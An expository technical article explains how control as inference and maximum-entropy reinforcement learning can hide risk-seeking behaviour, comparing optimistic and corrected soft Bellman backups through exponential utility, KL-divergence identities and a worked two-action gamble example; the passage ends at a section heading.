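# Hidden risk-seeking in control as inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

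## Expected reward, exponential utility and the soft maximum

Control as inference is an approach to decision-making that assumes an agent did well and infers which actions it probably took. The inferred actions give the agent a way of acting, so the tools of statistical inference can be used to choose actions. In the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) connects this approach to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and earns a bonus for keeping its actions random.

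When outcomes depend partly on chance, the plain calculation does not distinguish good choices from good luck, so an agent that follows it will accept gambles that lose on average. Levine calls this "risk seeking behavior", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning for economists. The flaw is easy to miss because the faulty formula looks nearly the same as the sound one. Telling them apart takes a few tools, most of which existed before machine learning researchers took up the problem.

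### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The usual model of a decision problem with several steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a and collects a reward r(s,a). The process then moves to state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). These probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run of the process from start to finish is a trajectory, and the total reward along it is the return, R. The standard problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of R over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

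Nobody has to compare whole policies to find the best one. The Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

Here V(s) is the value of a state, Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a there and acting well afterwards, and E averages over next states according to the dynamics. The calculation starts at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works backwards. Each application of the equation is a "backup", because it carries values back from later states to earlier ones. (Many problems also discount later rewards. Levine shows that a discount amounts to a fixed chance, at every step, that the process ends, so the formulas here leave it out.)

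We will use one example throughout, in which an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action leads to a state worth 2. The gamble leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Neither action gives any immediate reward. The Bellman equation gives the safe action a value of 2 and the gamble a value of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the agent chooses the safe action.

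### Certainty equivalents and exponential utility

Expected return doesn't account for risk, which matters to people. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the example of choosing between a sure 50 and a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the sure 50.

The certainty equivalent puts a number on such attitudes. It is the sure reward that a decision-maker values exactly as much as a given gamble. To compute it, pass each outcome through a utility function, take the average, and undo the function. With the utility exp(R/α), where exp(x) is e to the power x and α is a positive number called the temperature, the certainty equivalent is

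C(R) = α log E[exp(R/α)]

The exponential curves upwards, so good outcomes raise the average more than equally bad ones lower it. C(R) therefore equals the mean of R when R is certain and exceeds it otherwise. A decision-maker who ranks gambles by C(R) is risk-seeking.

For the gamble at α = 1, the average of exp(R) is 0.3 × e⁵ + 0.7 = 45.22, and the logarithm of that is 3.81. This decision-maker would therefore choose the gamble, whose average reward is 1.5, over the safe 2 and even over a sure 3.80.

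How strong the effect is depends on the temperature. When α is large, R/α is small and the first few terms of the series for the exponential are enough:

E[exp(R/α)] ≈ 1 + E[R]/α + E[R²]/(2α²)

Taking the logarithm to the same order, and multiplying by α, leaves

C(R) ≈ E[R] + Var[R]/(2α)

So at high temperatures the decision-maker adds a bonus for variance, which shrinks as α grows, leaving only the mean in the limit. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives the same expansion with β = 1/α. At low temperatures the exponential of the best outcome is much larger than all the others. If the best outcome has value m and probability p, then C(R) lies between m + α log p and m. As α shrinks to zero, C(R) therefore approaches m for any nonzero p.

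The gamble has a variance of 5.25, which gives these figures:

| Temperature α | Certainty equivalent | Mean plus variance/(2α) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| 0.1 | 4.88 | 27.75 |

The approximation is good at the top of the table but absurd at the bottom, where it is more than five times the largest prize. The gamble becomes more valuable than the safe 2 at a temperature of about 5.7. This threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would not change the choices of an agent that maximizes expected return, but under exponential utility it has the same effect on choices as halving α.

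Howard and Matheson introduced exponential utility into Markov decision processes in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They maximized the certainty equivalent of the reward, using backward recursion for finite processes and a separate procedure for infinite ones. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the first work in the field and with its name. Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973) studied linear systems with random noise, using the expected exponential of a quadratic form as the criterion. The optimal controllers depended on the covariance of the noise. Jacobson also showed that they matched the solutions of a cooperative and a noncooperative game, both without noise.

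Why the exponential, of all the curves that bend the right way? Mostly because it keeps the Bellman equation alive. Since exp((r+V)/α) = exp(r/α) × exp(V/α), a reward already in hand comes out of the average as a constant factor, and after the logarithm it is simply added on. The certainty equivalent of a long process can then be built one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] }

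With a square-root utility, for example, an agent's willingness to take the next gamble would depend on how much it had already won, so the state would have to include the running total. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives the general result that, among certainty equivalents, only the exponential family always rises by exactly the amount of a sure reward added to a gamble. This family includes the ordinary mean as a limiting case.

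People who deliberately adopt exponential utility often want a negative exponent, which puts the certainty equivalent below the mean and makes the agent cautious. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) is one example, and Granados and Pacheco are motivated by catastrophic failures in driving, robotics and finance. In control as inference the exponent is positive, but nobody chose it for its effect on how the agent treats risk.

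### The price of better luck

There is a second way to read the certainty equivalent, and it explains where the optimism comes from. It needs a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = sum over x of q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when q and p agree and positive when they differ. It is infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that p rules out. For any payoff V that depends on a random outcome x with distribution p,

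α log E_p[exp(V/α)] = max over q of { E_q[V] − α KL(q‖p) }

where the subscript shows which distribution supplies the average. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states the formula in full and credits it to Donsker and Varadhan (1975).

The proof is short. Let Z = E_p[exp(V/α)], and define a new distribution by reweighting p towards high payoffs:

q*(x) = p(x) exp(V(x)/α) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(x) = α log Z + α log(q*(x)/p(x)). Average this under any q and subtract α KL(q‖p). The terms in p cancel, and what remains is

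E_q[V] − α KL(q‖p) = α log Z − α KL(q‖q*)

The last term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. So the maximum is α log Z, and only q* reaches it. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves the risk-averse version by the same one-line comparison.

The right-hand side can be read as the problem of someone who may replace the true odds p with any odds q, with a penalty of α for each unit of KL divergence. In the running example at α = 1, the best q raises the probability of winning from 0.3 to about 0.985. The average payoff rises to 4.92, the penalty is 1.11, and the difference is 3.81, the certainty equivalent from before. A low temperature makes the penalty small, but q can only shift probability between outcomes that were already possible, so the value never exceeds 5.

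With the opposite sign in the exponent, the maximum over q becomes a minimum, so q is chosen to hurt the agent rather than help it, with a penalty for changing the probabilities. Jacobson's two games fit this description. Similarly, *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk-seeking agent as optimizing under favorable transitions and the risk-averse agent as optimizing under the worst ones.

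### Paying an agent to be random

The same identity has a second use, in which nobody bribes anything. An agent really does choose the distribution of its own actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards it for keeping that distribution spread out. The measure of spread is entropy, H(π) = −(sum over a of π(a|s) log π(a|s)), which is zero for a certain action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy-regularized objective is

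maximize E[ sum over steps of r(s,a) + α H(π) ]

with the average taken under the true dynamics. The temperature now sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. A common variant replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, α KL(π‖π₀), for straying from a reference policy π₀. If π₀ makes all actions equally likely, the two objectives differ by a constant, α times the logarithm of the number of actions, at each step. They then rank policies identically when the number of steps and the number of actions are fixed.

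At a single state, the agent must find the π that maximizes the average of Q plus α times the entropy. That is the KL identity again with actions in place of outcomes, and its solution is

V(s) = α log (sum over a of exp(Q(s,a)/α))

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains both lines this way. The first is a soft maximum, or log-sum-exp. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) bounds it at temperature 1 between the true maximum and the true maximum plus the logarithm of the number of actions. At temperature α, the gap between these bounds is α times as large. The certainty equivalent has the same form, but with a probability-weighted average in place of the sum. This difference matters at high temperatures, where the certainty equivalent approaches the mean while the soft maximum keeps growing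 because it includes the entropy bonus.

In the running example at α = 1, with action values of 2 and 1.5, the agent plays safe with probability 0.62 and gambles with probability 0.38. It isn't risk-seeking, because it values the gamble at 1.5, the correct average. It sometimes gambles because the objective rewards variety. Acting randomly is different from seeking risk, though one temperature can control both.

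### One formula, two backups

Control as inference can lead to either of two backups. The optimistic backup comes from conditioning the whole process on success, chance included:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)]

The corrected backup comes from maximizing the entropy-regularized objective with the dynamics held fixed:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

In both, V(s) is the soft maximum of Q over actions. They differ only in whether the soft maximum also covers next states. Taking it over actions is harmless because the agent controls them, but taking it over next states treats the agent as choosing outcomes that chance determines. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning energy storage, applies the KL identity separately to the controls and to the transitions.

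Rosas and colleagues write down a single equation with one inverse temperature for actions and another for next states. Bhole and colleagues, working with costs instead of rewards, do much the same with two separate KL penalties. Translated into rewards, the main cases line up as follows:

| Backup | Over actions | Over next states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman | maximum | average |
| Risk-seeking exponential utility | maximum | soft maximum |
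| Corrected | soft maximum | average |
| Optimistic | soft maximum | soft maximum |

The difference disappears when the dynamics are deterministic, because only one next state is possible and the average and the soft maximum both equal its value. Testing a method only in deterministic environments will therefore never reveal the problem.

When outcomes are random, the two backups give different results. At α = 1 the optimistic backup values the gamble at 3.81 and the safe action still at 2, so the agent gambles with probability 0.86, compared with 0.38 under the corrected backup. Lowering the temperature to make the agent less erratic doesn't help. As α falls to zero, the corrected backup becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, and the agent settles on the safe action. In that limit the optimistic backup instead values every action by its best possible next state, so the gamble's value rises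 to 5 and the agent takes it every time. Raising the temperature shrinks the bonus for luck but also makes the actions close to random, because the same α controls both.

Papers use "soft Bellman backup" and similar terms for both formulas, so a reader has to check whether the average over p(s'|s,a) is inside or outside the exponential and, if it is inside, whether the agent or the environment determines s'. Levine reserves the term for the corrected form, and the "soft Bellman operator" in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* is also the corrected form. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2021) derives the optimistic form as its "soft Bellman backup equation", because it mostly studies a problem in which the agent may alter the dynamics as well as the policy. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy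 Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also puts next states inside the exponential in its "soft Bellman equation", but there the model being trained generates the next state, so the next state is the model's action and does not depend on luck.

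## How conditioning on success produces exponential utility

The optimistic backup follows from applying Bayes' rule to a small probability model. The model has no explicit term for risk, and each step of the derivation is valid. Exponential utility enters at the start, through the rule that converts rewards into probabilities.

### Rewards as evidence of success

The model keeps the states, actions and dynamics of the Markov decision process and adds a prior policy ρ(a|s), which gives the probabilities of the actions before any news of how the run went. Most authors make it uniform. To bring in rewards, Levine attaches a yes/no variable O_t to each step t. This "optimality variable" equals 1 with probability

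p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t,a_t)/α)

Nobody observes these variables. The calculation conditions on all of them equaling 1 (call this event "success") and infers which actions the agent probably took. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from filtering real runs by whether they reached a goal. A real run either succeeded or failed, whereas here every run succeeds with some probability that depends on its rewards.

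Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rule only works if no reward is positive. Levine fixes this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. When every run has the same number of steps, this scales the weight of every trajectory by the same factor, which then cancels. In the running example, the end-state rewards of 5, 2 and 0 become 0, −3 and −5. At α = 1, the corresponding success probabilities are 1, 0.0498 and 0.0067.

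Levine admits that the exponential may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". Its convenience is that the probability of succeeding at every step is a product, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. A trajectory with return R therefore succeeds with probability exp(R/α). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each trajectory τ once success is taken as given:

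p(τ | success) ∝ p(s_1) × (product over steps of ρ(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)) × exp(R(τ)/α)

A trajectory's posterior weight is its probability before conditioning times the exponential of its return. If the dynamics are deterministic and the prior over actions is uniform, all feasible trajectories from a given start are equally probable before conditioning, so their weights differ only because their returns differ. If the dynamics are random, a lucky transition raises a trajectory's weight just as a good action does.

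The running example has only three trajectories, so the whole calculation fits in a table. The prior is uniform and α = 1:

| Trajectory | Prior probability | Probability of success | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 0.0498 | 0.140 |
| Gamble, win | 0.15 | 1 | 0.846 |
| Gamble, lose | 0.35 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |

Adding the last two rows gives the gamble a posterior probability of 0.86, the figure that the optimistic backup produced earlier. Almost all of it comes from the winning run. (The posterior also has the gamble winning far more often than three times in ten, because conditioning changes the apparent dynamics along with the actions.)

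### Deriving the optimistic backup

Nobody can list all the trajectories of a long problem. Inference in a chain of variables avoids this by passing "messages" backwards from the last step. Levine uses two kinds:

β_t(s,a) = probability that steps t to T all succeed, given state s and action a at step t

β_t(s) = the same probability, given only the state s

These are probabilities of success, so they need not add up to 1 across states or actions. The message for a state averages over the actions the prior policy might take there:

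β_t(s) = sum over a of ρ(a|s) β_t(s,a)

The message for a state and action takes two steps. Given s and a, success now is independent of success later, so the two probabilities multiply:

β_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) × p(steps t+1 to T succeed | s, a)

Later success depends on s and a only through the next state, so the second factor is an average over next states:

β_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) × (sum over s' of p(s'|s,a) β_{t+1}(s'))

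Now define Q(s,a) = α log β_t(s,a) and V(s) = α log β_t(s). Substituting exp(V(s')/α) for the message at the next state and taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) = α log { exp(r(s,a)/α) × E[exp(V(s')/α)] }

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)]

This is the optimistic backup. The first message equation becomes

V(s) = α log (sum over a of ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α))

With a uniform prior over a fixed number of actions, this differs from the soft maximum only by the constant already met, which Levine drops. A prior that isn't uniform can go into the rewards instead, by adding α log ρ(a|s) to each. Bayes' rule also supplies the policy:

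p(a | s, success) = ρ(a|s) β_t(s,a)/β_t(s) = ρ(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Earlier optimality variables drop out, because in a Markov process the past has no bearing on the best action once the state is known.

Averaging the messages over next states is correct, because the probability of success from the current state is the average of the probabilities of success from the possible next states. In the example, the gamble succeeds with probability 0.305 and the safe action with probability 0.050, so an agent that cared only about the event "success" would be right to take the gamble, which is about six times as likely to succeed. It is a mistake, however, to interpret the logarithm of the probability of success as an expected reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accordingly treats the optimism as an artifact of exact inference in this model.

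When the dynamics are deterministic, the optimistic and corrected backups are both Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), and the posterior policy is exactly the maximum-entropy policy.

People keep using the messages partly because their equations are linear, with no maximum or logarithm. Bhole and colleagues show that β(s) is therefore the average of exp(R/α) over runs that start in s and follow the prior policy, so simulating that policy is enough to estimate it. This makes V(s) the certainty equivalent, under exponential utility, of the return from s onwards when all later actions come from the prior.

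### Three things called exponential utility

Whether conditioning on success "amounts to" exponential utility, as is commonly said, depends on which part of the calculation is meant: the log-evidence, the policy that makes success most likely, or the posterior policy.

The log-evidence is the logarithm of the overall probability of success. Multiplied by α, it is

α log p(success) = α log E_ρ[exp(R/α)]

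where the average covers both the dynamics and the prior's random actions. That is exactly the exponential-utility certainty equivalent of the return, but for the prior policy, which nobody proposes to follow. In the example it is 3.27, after adding back the 5 subtracted earlier.

If the policy may instead vary, we can look for the one that makes success most probable. *Deterministic Trajectory Optimization through Probabilistic Optimal Control* (Filabadi, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2024) proves that this policy also maximizes exponential utility. Under any policy, the probability of success is the average of p(success | τ) over trajectories, so p(success | τ) acts as the utility function, and Levine's rule sets it to exp(R/α). A different rule for turning returns into success probabilities would have produced a different utility. Howard and Matheson studied this same problem, which uses a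 hard maximum over actions. In the example, its solution is to gamble every time.

The posterior policy solves neither problem exactly. It uses the same certainty equivalent over next states but a soft maximum over actions. The table scores all three policies by exponential utility and by average reward at α = 1:

| Policy | Probability of gambling | Certainty equivalent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
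| Prior | 0.50 | 3.27 | 1.75 |
| Posterior | 0.86 | 3.69 | 1.57 |
| Exponential-utility optimum | 1 | 3.81 | 1.50 |

The posterior policy's exponential utility is always at least as high as the prior's and never higher than the optimum. Here, each gain in exponential utility comes with a loss in average reward.

According to *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026), control as inference with optimality variables differs from ordinary planning because it exponentiates the return of each run before averaging over chance. The paper's own method first computes the expected return of each deterministic policy, then uses inference to represent uncertainty about which policy to choose.

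According to Filabadi and colleagues, the early papers that encoded costs in a graphical model already noted that maximizing the likelihood of success was not the same as minimizing expected cost. Later work identified maximizing this likelihood as risk-sensitive control. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) made the connection for an existing robot-planning method, Approximate Inference Control. They found that taking the most likely policy from that method gives approximately optimal risk-seeking controls. The question of what the posterior policy itself optimizes stayed open for longer.

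### What the posterior policy optimizes

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, approach the question by trying to imitate the posterior. An agent cannot change the dynamics, so in a random environment it usually cannot reproduce the posterior distribution over trajectories. It can look for the policy whose trajectories, under the true dynamics, come closest. The answer depends on how one measures closeness. Ito and Kashima use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. In the version they need, which has order 1 + η,

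D(P‖Q) = (1/η) log (sum over x of P(x)^(1+η) Q(x)^(−η))

and as η approaches zero this becomes KL(P‖Q). They work in costs at a temperature of 1. Translated into rewards and a general temperature, their first main result is that minimizing this divergence is equivalent to maximizing

J(π) = −(α/η) log E_π[exp(−(η/α) G)]

G = sum over steps of (r(s,a) − α log π(a|s))

G is the return plus a bonus for each action, and the bonus is larger for actions the policy was less likely to take. The average bonus is α times the policy's entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Here, however, the bonus is inside the exponential with the reward, so Ito and Kashima call it log-probability regularization instead of entropy regularization. For small η, J(π) is roughly the mean of G minus η/(2α) times its variance, so the agent is risk-averse when η is positive and risk-seeking when η is negative.

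For every η above −1 other than zero, the solution has the familiar form. The policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), V is the soft maximum of Q over actions, and the risk attitude affects only the treatment of next states:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (α/η) log E[exp(−(η/α) V(s'))]

The proof works backwards from the last step. At each state, the objective equals the soft maximum of Q minus α times the Rényi divergence between the chosen action probabilities and those of the proposed policy. The divergence is zero only when the two agree, so the proposed policy is the only optimal one.

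Setting η = −1 in the formula for Q gives the optimistic backup, and letting η approach zero gives the corrected one. In the running example, again at α = 1:

| η | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (limit) | 3.81 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 2.94 | 0.72 |
| 0 (limit) | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

So the posterior policy is the limit of the best policies in this family as η falls to −1, and Ito and Kashima call it risk-seeking in that sense. At η = −1 itself, the log-probability term cancels the policy's own probabilities, so all policies that give every action nonzero probability get the same score, and the objective no longer singles out the posterior.

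Bhole and colleagues offer a complementary answer that avoids this difficulty. Let the agent choose both a policy π and a set of invented transition probabilities q, and have it maximize

E[R] − α KL(π‖ρ) − α KL(q‖p)

with the KL terms summed over steps and averages taken under π and q. The best π is exactly the posterior policy, and the maximum is α times the log-evidence. The price is that the agent in this problem has to believe it can influence chance. Ito and Kashima's version keeps the true dynamics and reaches the posterior only as a limit. Both agree about what the policy does with a gamble.

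### Why deterministic systems hide the difference

Ito and Kashima also prove that when the dynamics are deterministic, every η gives the same policy, the ordinary maximum-entropy one. Cautious and bold agents therefore act alike, even though the policy is random and returns still vary from run to run.

The log-probability bonus cancels it exactly. In a deterministic system the optimal policy satisfies α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s), so each step contributes

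r(s,a) − α log π(a|s) = V(s) − V(s')

When we sum the rewards and bonuses over a run, including any final reward, the intermediate values cancel and the total, G, equals V(s_1). Runs with low rewards used unlikely actions, and the bonus for those actions makes up the difference. G is the same on every run, so there is no variance to seek or avoid.

Linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, which Jacobson studied, are another special case. For these systems, the average action under the regularized policy equals the action of the risk-sensitive controller without regularization. Regularization only adds randomness around that action, whereas in general it also shifts the mean. Ito and Kashima also tried replacing the log-probability term with a Rényi entropy. The optimal policy keeps its form, and only a coefficient in the soft maximum changes.

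Their experiment used soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, modified to include η. They trained it on Pendulum-v1, a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pendulum, and saw no significant differences in performance between values of η. They then took one trained policy for each value and lengthened the pendulum from 1.0 to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. The more risk-seeking policies, those with smaller η, lost more performance. At η = 0.02 the distribution of costs barely changed, while the distribution for standard soft actor-critic developed a second peak at high cost when the length was 1.5.

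This experiment is weak evidence about risk attitudes. Only the starting position in Pendulum-v1 is random, so by the paper's theorem exact optimization would give the same policy at every η. The differences probably come from approximations in learning, or from the choice of a single policy for each setting. Training also became numerically unstable and failed when |η| exceeded 0.03, so the experiment has no results near the posterior's value of −1.

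*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) extends the equivalence to systems that evolve continuously under random noise. Its theorem needs stronger assumptions, namely that noise and control act on the system through the same channels and that the cost of control has a particular relation to the size of the noise. The paper is purely theoretical.

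### Repeating the update

A posterior policy can serve as the prior for another round of inference. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by the ratio of the two success probabilities, about 6.1, so the agent soon gambles almost every time. Rawlik and colleagues show that this iteration converges to the exponential-utility optimum in general. Repeating the inference therefore removes the randomness in the actions, but the policy remains risk-seeking.

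Filabadi and colleagues derive the same procedure from expectation-maximization, a standard method for finding the model parameters that make the observed data most likely. Here the data are the successes and the parameters are the policy. One step computes the posterior over trajectories under the current policy, and the other finds the policy that best fits those trajectories, which is the posterior policy. No round lowers the probability of success, so the posterior policy scores at least as well as the prior in exponential utility. In general, expectation-maximization is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, but with finitely many states, actions and steps, it reaches the global optimum if the first prior gives every action nonzero probability.

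A second way to fit a policy to the posterior gives a different result. Let P_π be the distribution of trajectories when the agent follows π under the true dynamics, and let P* be the posterior. Because the KL divergence is not symmetric, we can minimize either KL(P_π ‖ P*) or KL(P* ‖ P_π). *Probabilistic Control and Majorization of Optimal Control* (Lefebvre, 2022) studies both.

Minimizing KL(P*‖P_π), the moment projection or M-projection, amounts to copying the actions in successful runs. Luck in those runs influences which actions get copied, and the result is the posterior policy. Minimizing KL(P_π‖P*), the information projection or I-projection, evaluates the policy on runs it would produce itself. The dynamics in P_π and P* then cancel, leaving the problem of maximizing expected return minus α KL(π‖ρ). The corrected backup solves this problem.

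If each solution becomes the next prior, the two projections move apart:

| Rounds | Probability of gambling, M-projection | Probability of gambling, I-projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The I-projection improves the expected return. Its objective is the expected return minus a penalty for leaving the current policy, so the objective never exceeds the expected return, and the two are equal at the current policy. Any policy that raises the objective must therefore raise the expected return by at least as much. Lefebvre calls this relation majorization (when the problem is written in costs, the penalized objective lies above the true one), and Bhole and colleagues prove it for both the risk-neutral and the risk-sensitive problem.

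Steady improvement alone doesn't guarantee reaching the best policy. Rawlik and colleagues prove that the I-projection does reach it, provided the starting policy gives every action some probability. They also show that after N rounds, the average shortfall from any comparison policy is at most α/N times the KL divergence between that policy's trajectories and those of the starting policy.

The M-projection is still attractive because it is easier to compute than the I-projection, which requires dynamic programming. Filabadi and colleagues note that off-the-shelf methods for Bayesian smoothing, which estimate hidden variables from a whole sequence of observations, can calculate the posterior policy. They also let expectation-maximization adjust the temperature, setting α to the expected cost per step. This doesn't affect which policy is optimal in deterministic systems, but it changes the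 problem in random ones, as they point out. Because α falls as costs fall, the agent would become more risk-seeking as it improved.

Rawlik and colleagues suggest using the easy computation at a high temperature, where exponential utility is close to the mean, and repeating it to remove the randomness that a high temperature would leave in the actions. This works in the example, because at α = 10 the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 1.78, below the safe 2, and the iteration settles on the safe action. But each round barely changes the odds, so the agent needs 133 rounds to play safe 95% of the time, compared with six for the I-projection at α = 1.

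## What the optimistic model believes, and how large the error is

Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of next states as well as those of actions. Later success from a state s' has probability proportional to exp(V(s')/α), so Bayes' rule gives

p(s' | s, a, success) = p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are the tilted dynamics. For any two next states, the tilt multiplies their odds by the exponential of the difference in their values, divided by α. In the running gamble at α = 1, the difference is 5 and e⁵ is about 148, so the odds of winning rise from 3 to 7 against to about 64 to 1 in favor. If the starting state is also random, conditioning tilts its distribution too, as Levine notes.

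The tilted dynamics are the same distribution that solved the KL problem in the first section. The optimistic backup can therefore be written as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + max over q of { E_q[V(s')] − α KL(q‖p) }

The agent behaves as if it could improve its odds, with a penalty of α per unit of KL divergence from the true ones. In Levine's explanation of the risk-seeking, an agent with even a little influence over the dynamics would use it to remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in problems where success means reaching a goal.

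### The price of luck

How much can one good outcome count for? Suppose an action leads to a state of value v with probability p. The average of exp(V/α) is a sum of positive terms, and one of them is p exp(v/α). The whole sum is at least as large as that term, so after taking logarithms

α log E[exp(V/α)] ≥ v − α log(1/p)

Setting the good outcome's probability to 1 in the optimistic model gives the same bound, with a KL divergence of log(1/p). Making an outcome ten times less likely therefore lowers the bound by at most 2.3α. At α = 1, the bound for a one-in-a-million chance is only 13.8 below the value of the outcome itself. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of 16 is then valued at 2.18 or more, above the safe action's 2, although that chance adds only 0.000016 to the average.

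The bound doesn't depend on the other outcomes, so it holds however bad they are. Suppose losing the gamble in the running example gives a reward of −10 instead of 0. The gamble's average reward falls from 1.5 to −5.5, and at α = 1 an agent using the corrected backup gambles about once in 1,800 tries. Under the optimistic backup, the gamble's value falls only from 3.81 to 3.80, and the agent still gambles 86% of the time. The optimistic agent's average reward is −4.43, compared with almost exactly 2 for the corrected agent.

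With the original payoffs, the optimistic agent loses less reward. It puts the chance of winning at 98.5% instead of 30%, and earns 1.57 on average, while the corrected agent earns 1.81. The loss is small only because the gamble is nearly as good as the safe action. The error in the predicted reward is much larger. Averaging the payoffs under both the posterior policy and the tilted dynamics gives a prediction of 4.51, almost three times what the agent will get.

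An agent that maximizes expected reward prefers the gamble when the probability of winning is above 40%. An agent that uses the optimistic backup at α = 1 prefers it when the probability is above 4.3%.

### Lowering the temperature makes it worse

The next table repeats the comparison at other temperatures:

| α | Believed chance of winning | Gambles, optimistic | Gambles, corrected | Average reward, optimistic | Average reward, corrected |
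|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

When α is below about 5.7, the optimistic agent chooses the gamble more often than the safe action, and it earns less on average than the 1.75 it would get by choosing between them with a coin toss.

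As α falls to zero, the optimistic backup approaches this equation instead of the ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + max over possible s' of V(s') }

This is best-case planning, in which the planner picks the outcomes along with the actions. The probability of a transition matters only in whether it is zero. That distinction is unreliable, because a model with Gaussian noise rules out no transition and a learned model may give some probability to transitions that never happen.

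*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in a practical algorithm. The algorithm plans robot-like movements by treating low cost as an observation and inferring the inputs that would explain it. When the temperature is too low, the optimizer exploits the random disturbances. It can also exploit uncertainty that comes only from approximations in the inference.

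### Many gambles

Suppose an agent takes n independent copies of the running gamble. Because the gambles are independent, the average of exp(R/α) for the total reward R is the product of the averages for each gamble, so the certainty equivalents add up. At α = 1, the optimistic model overvalues each gamble by 2.31, so it values 100 of them at 381 when their true average total is 150. Under the tilted dynamics, the agent would be expected to win 98 or 99 of the 100 gambles, but the true probability of winning at least 98 is below one in 10⁴⁷.

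The law of large numbers doesn't help, even though the average payoff per gamble becomes more predictable as n grows. The exponential applies to the total payoff, and the premium grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of n.

The effect on choices depends on when the agent commits. If it chooses at each step, it gambles 86% of the time, as before. If it must instead choose at the start between a route with ten gambles and a route with ten safe rewards of 2, the routes' optimistic values differ by 18.1, and it takes the safe route about once in 70 million tries. The corrected agent takes the safe route more than 99% of the time. Longer commitments have the same effect on this choice as lower temperatures.

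Dividing a fixed stake has the opposite effect. Ten independent gambles with a prize of 0.5 each have the same total average as the original gamble, 1.5, but their optimistic value at α = 1 is only 1.78, so the agent prefers the safe option, worth 2. The premium depends on how much reward is decided by a single chance event, relative to α. For small premiums, the variance formula from the first section applies to the whole return. Luck that persists from step to step adds to that variance, so the premium grows faster than in the independent case.

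### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

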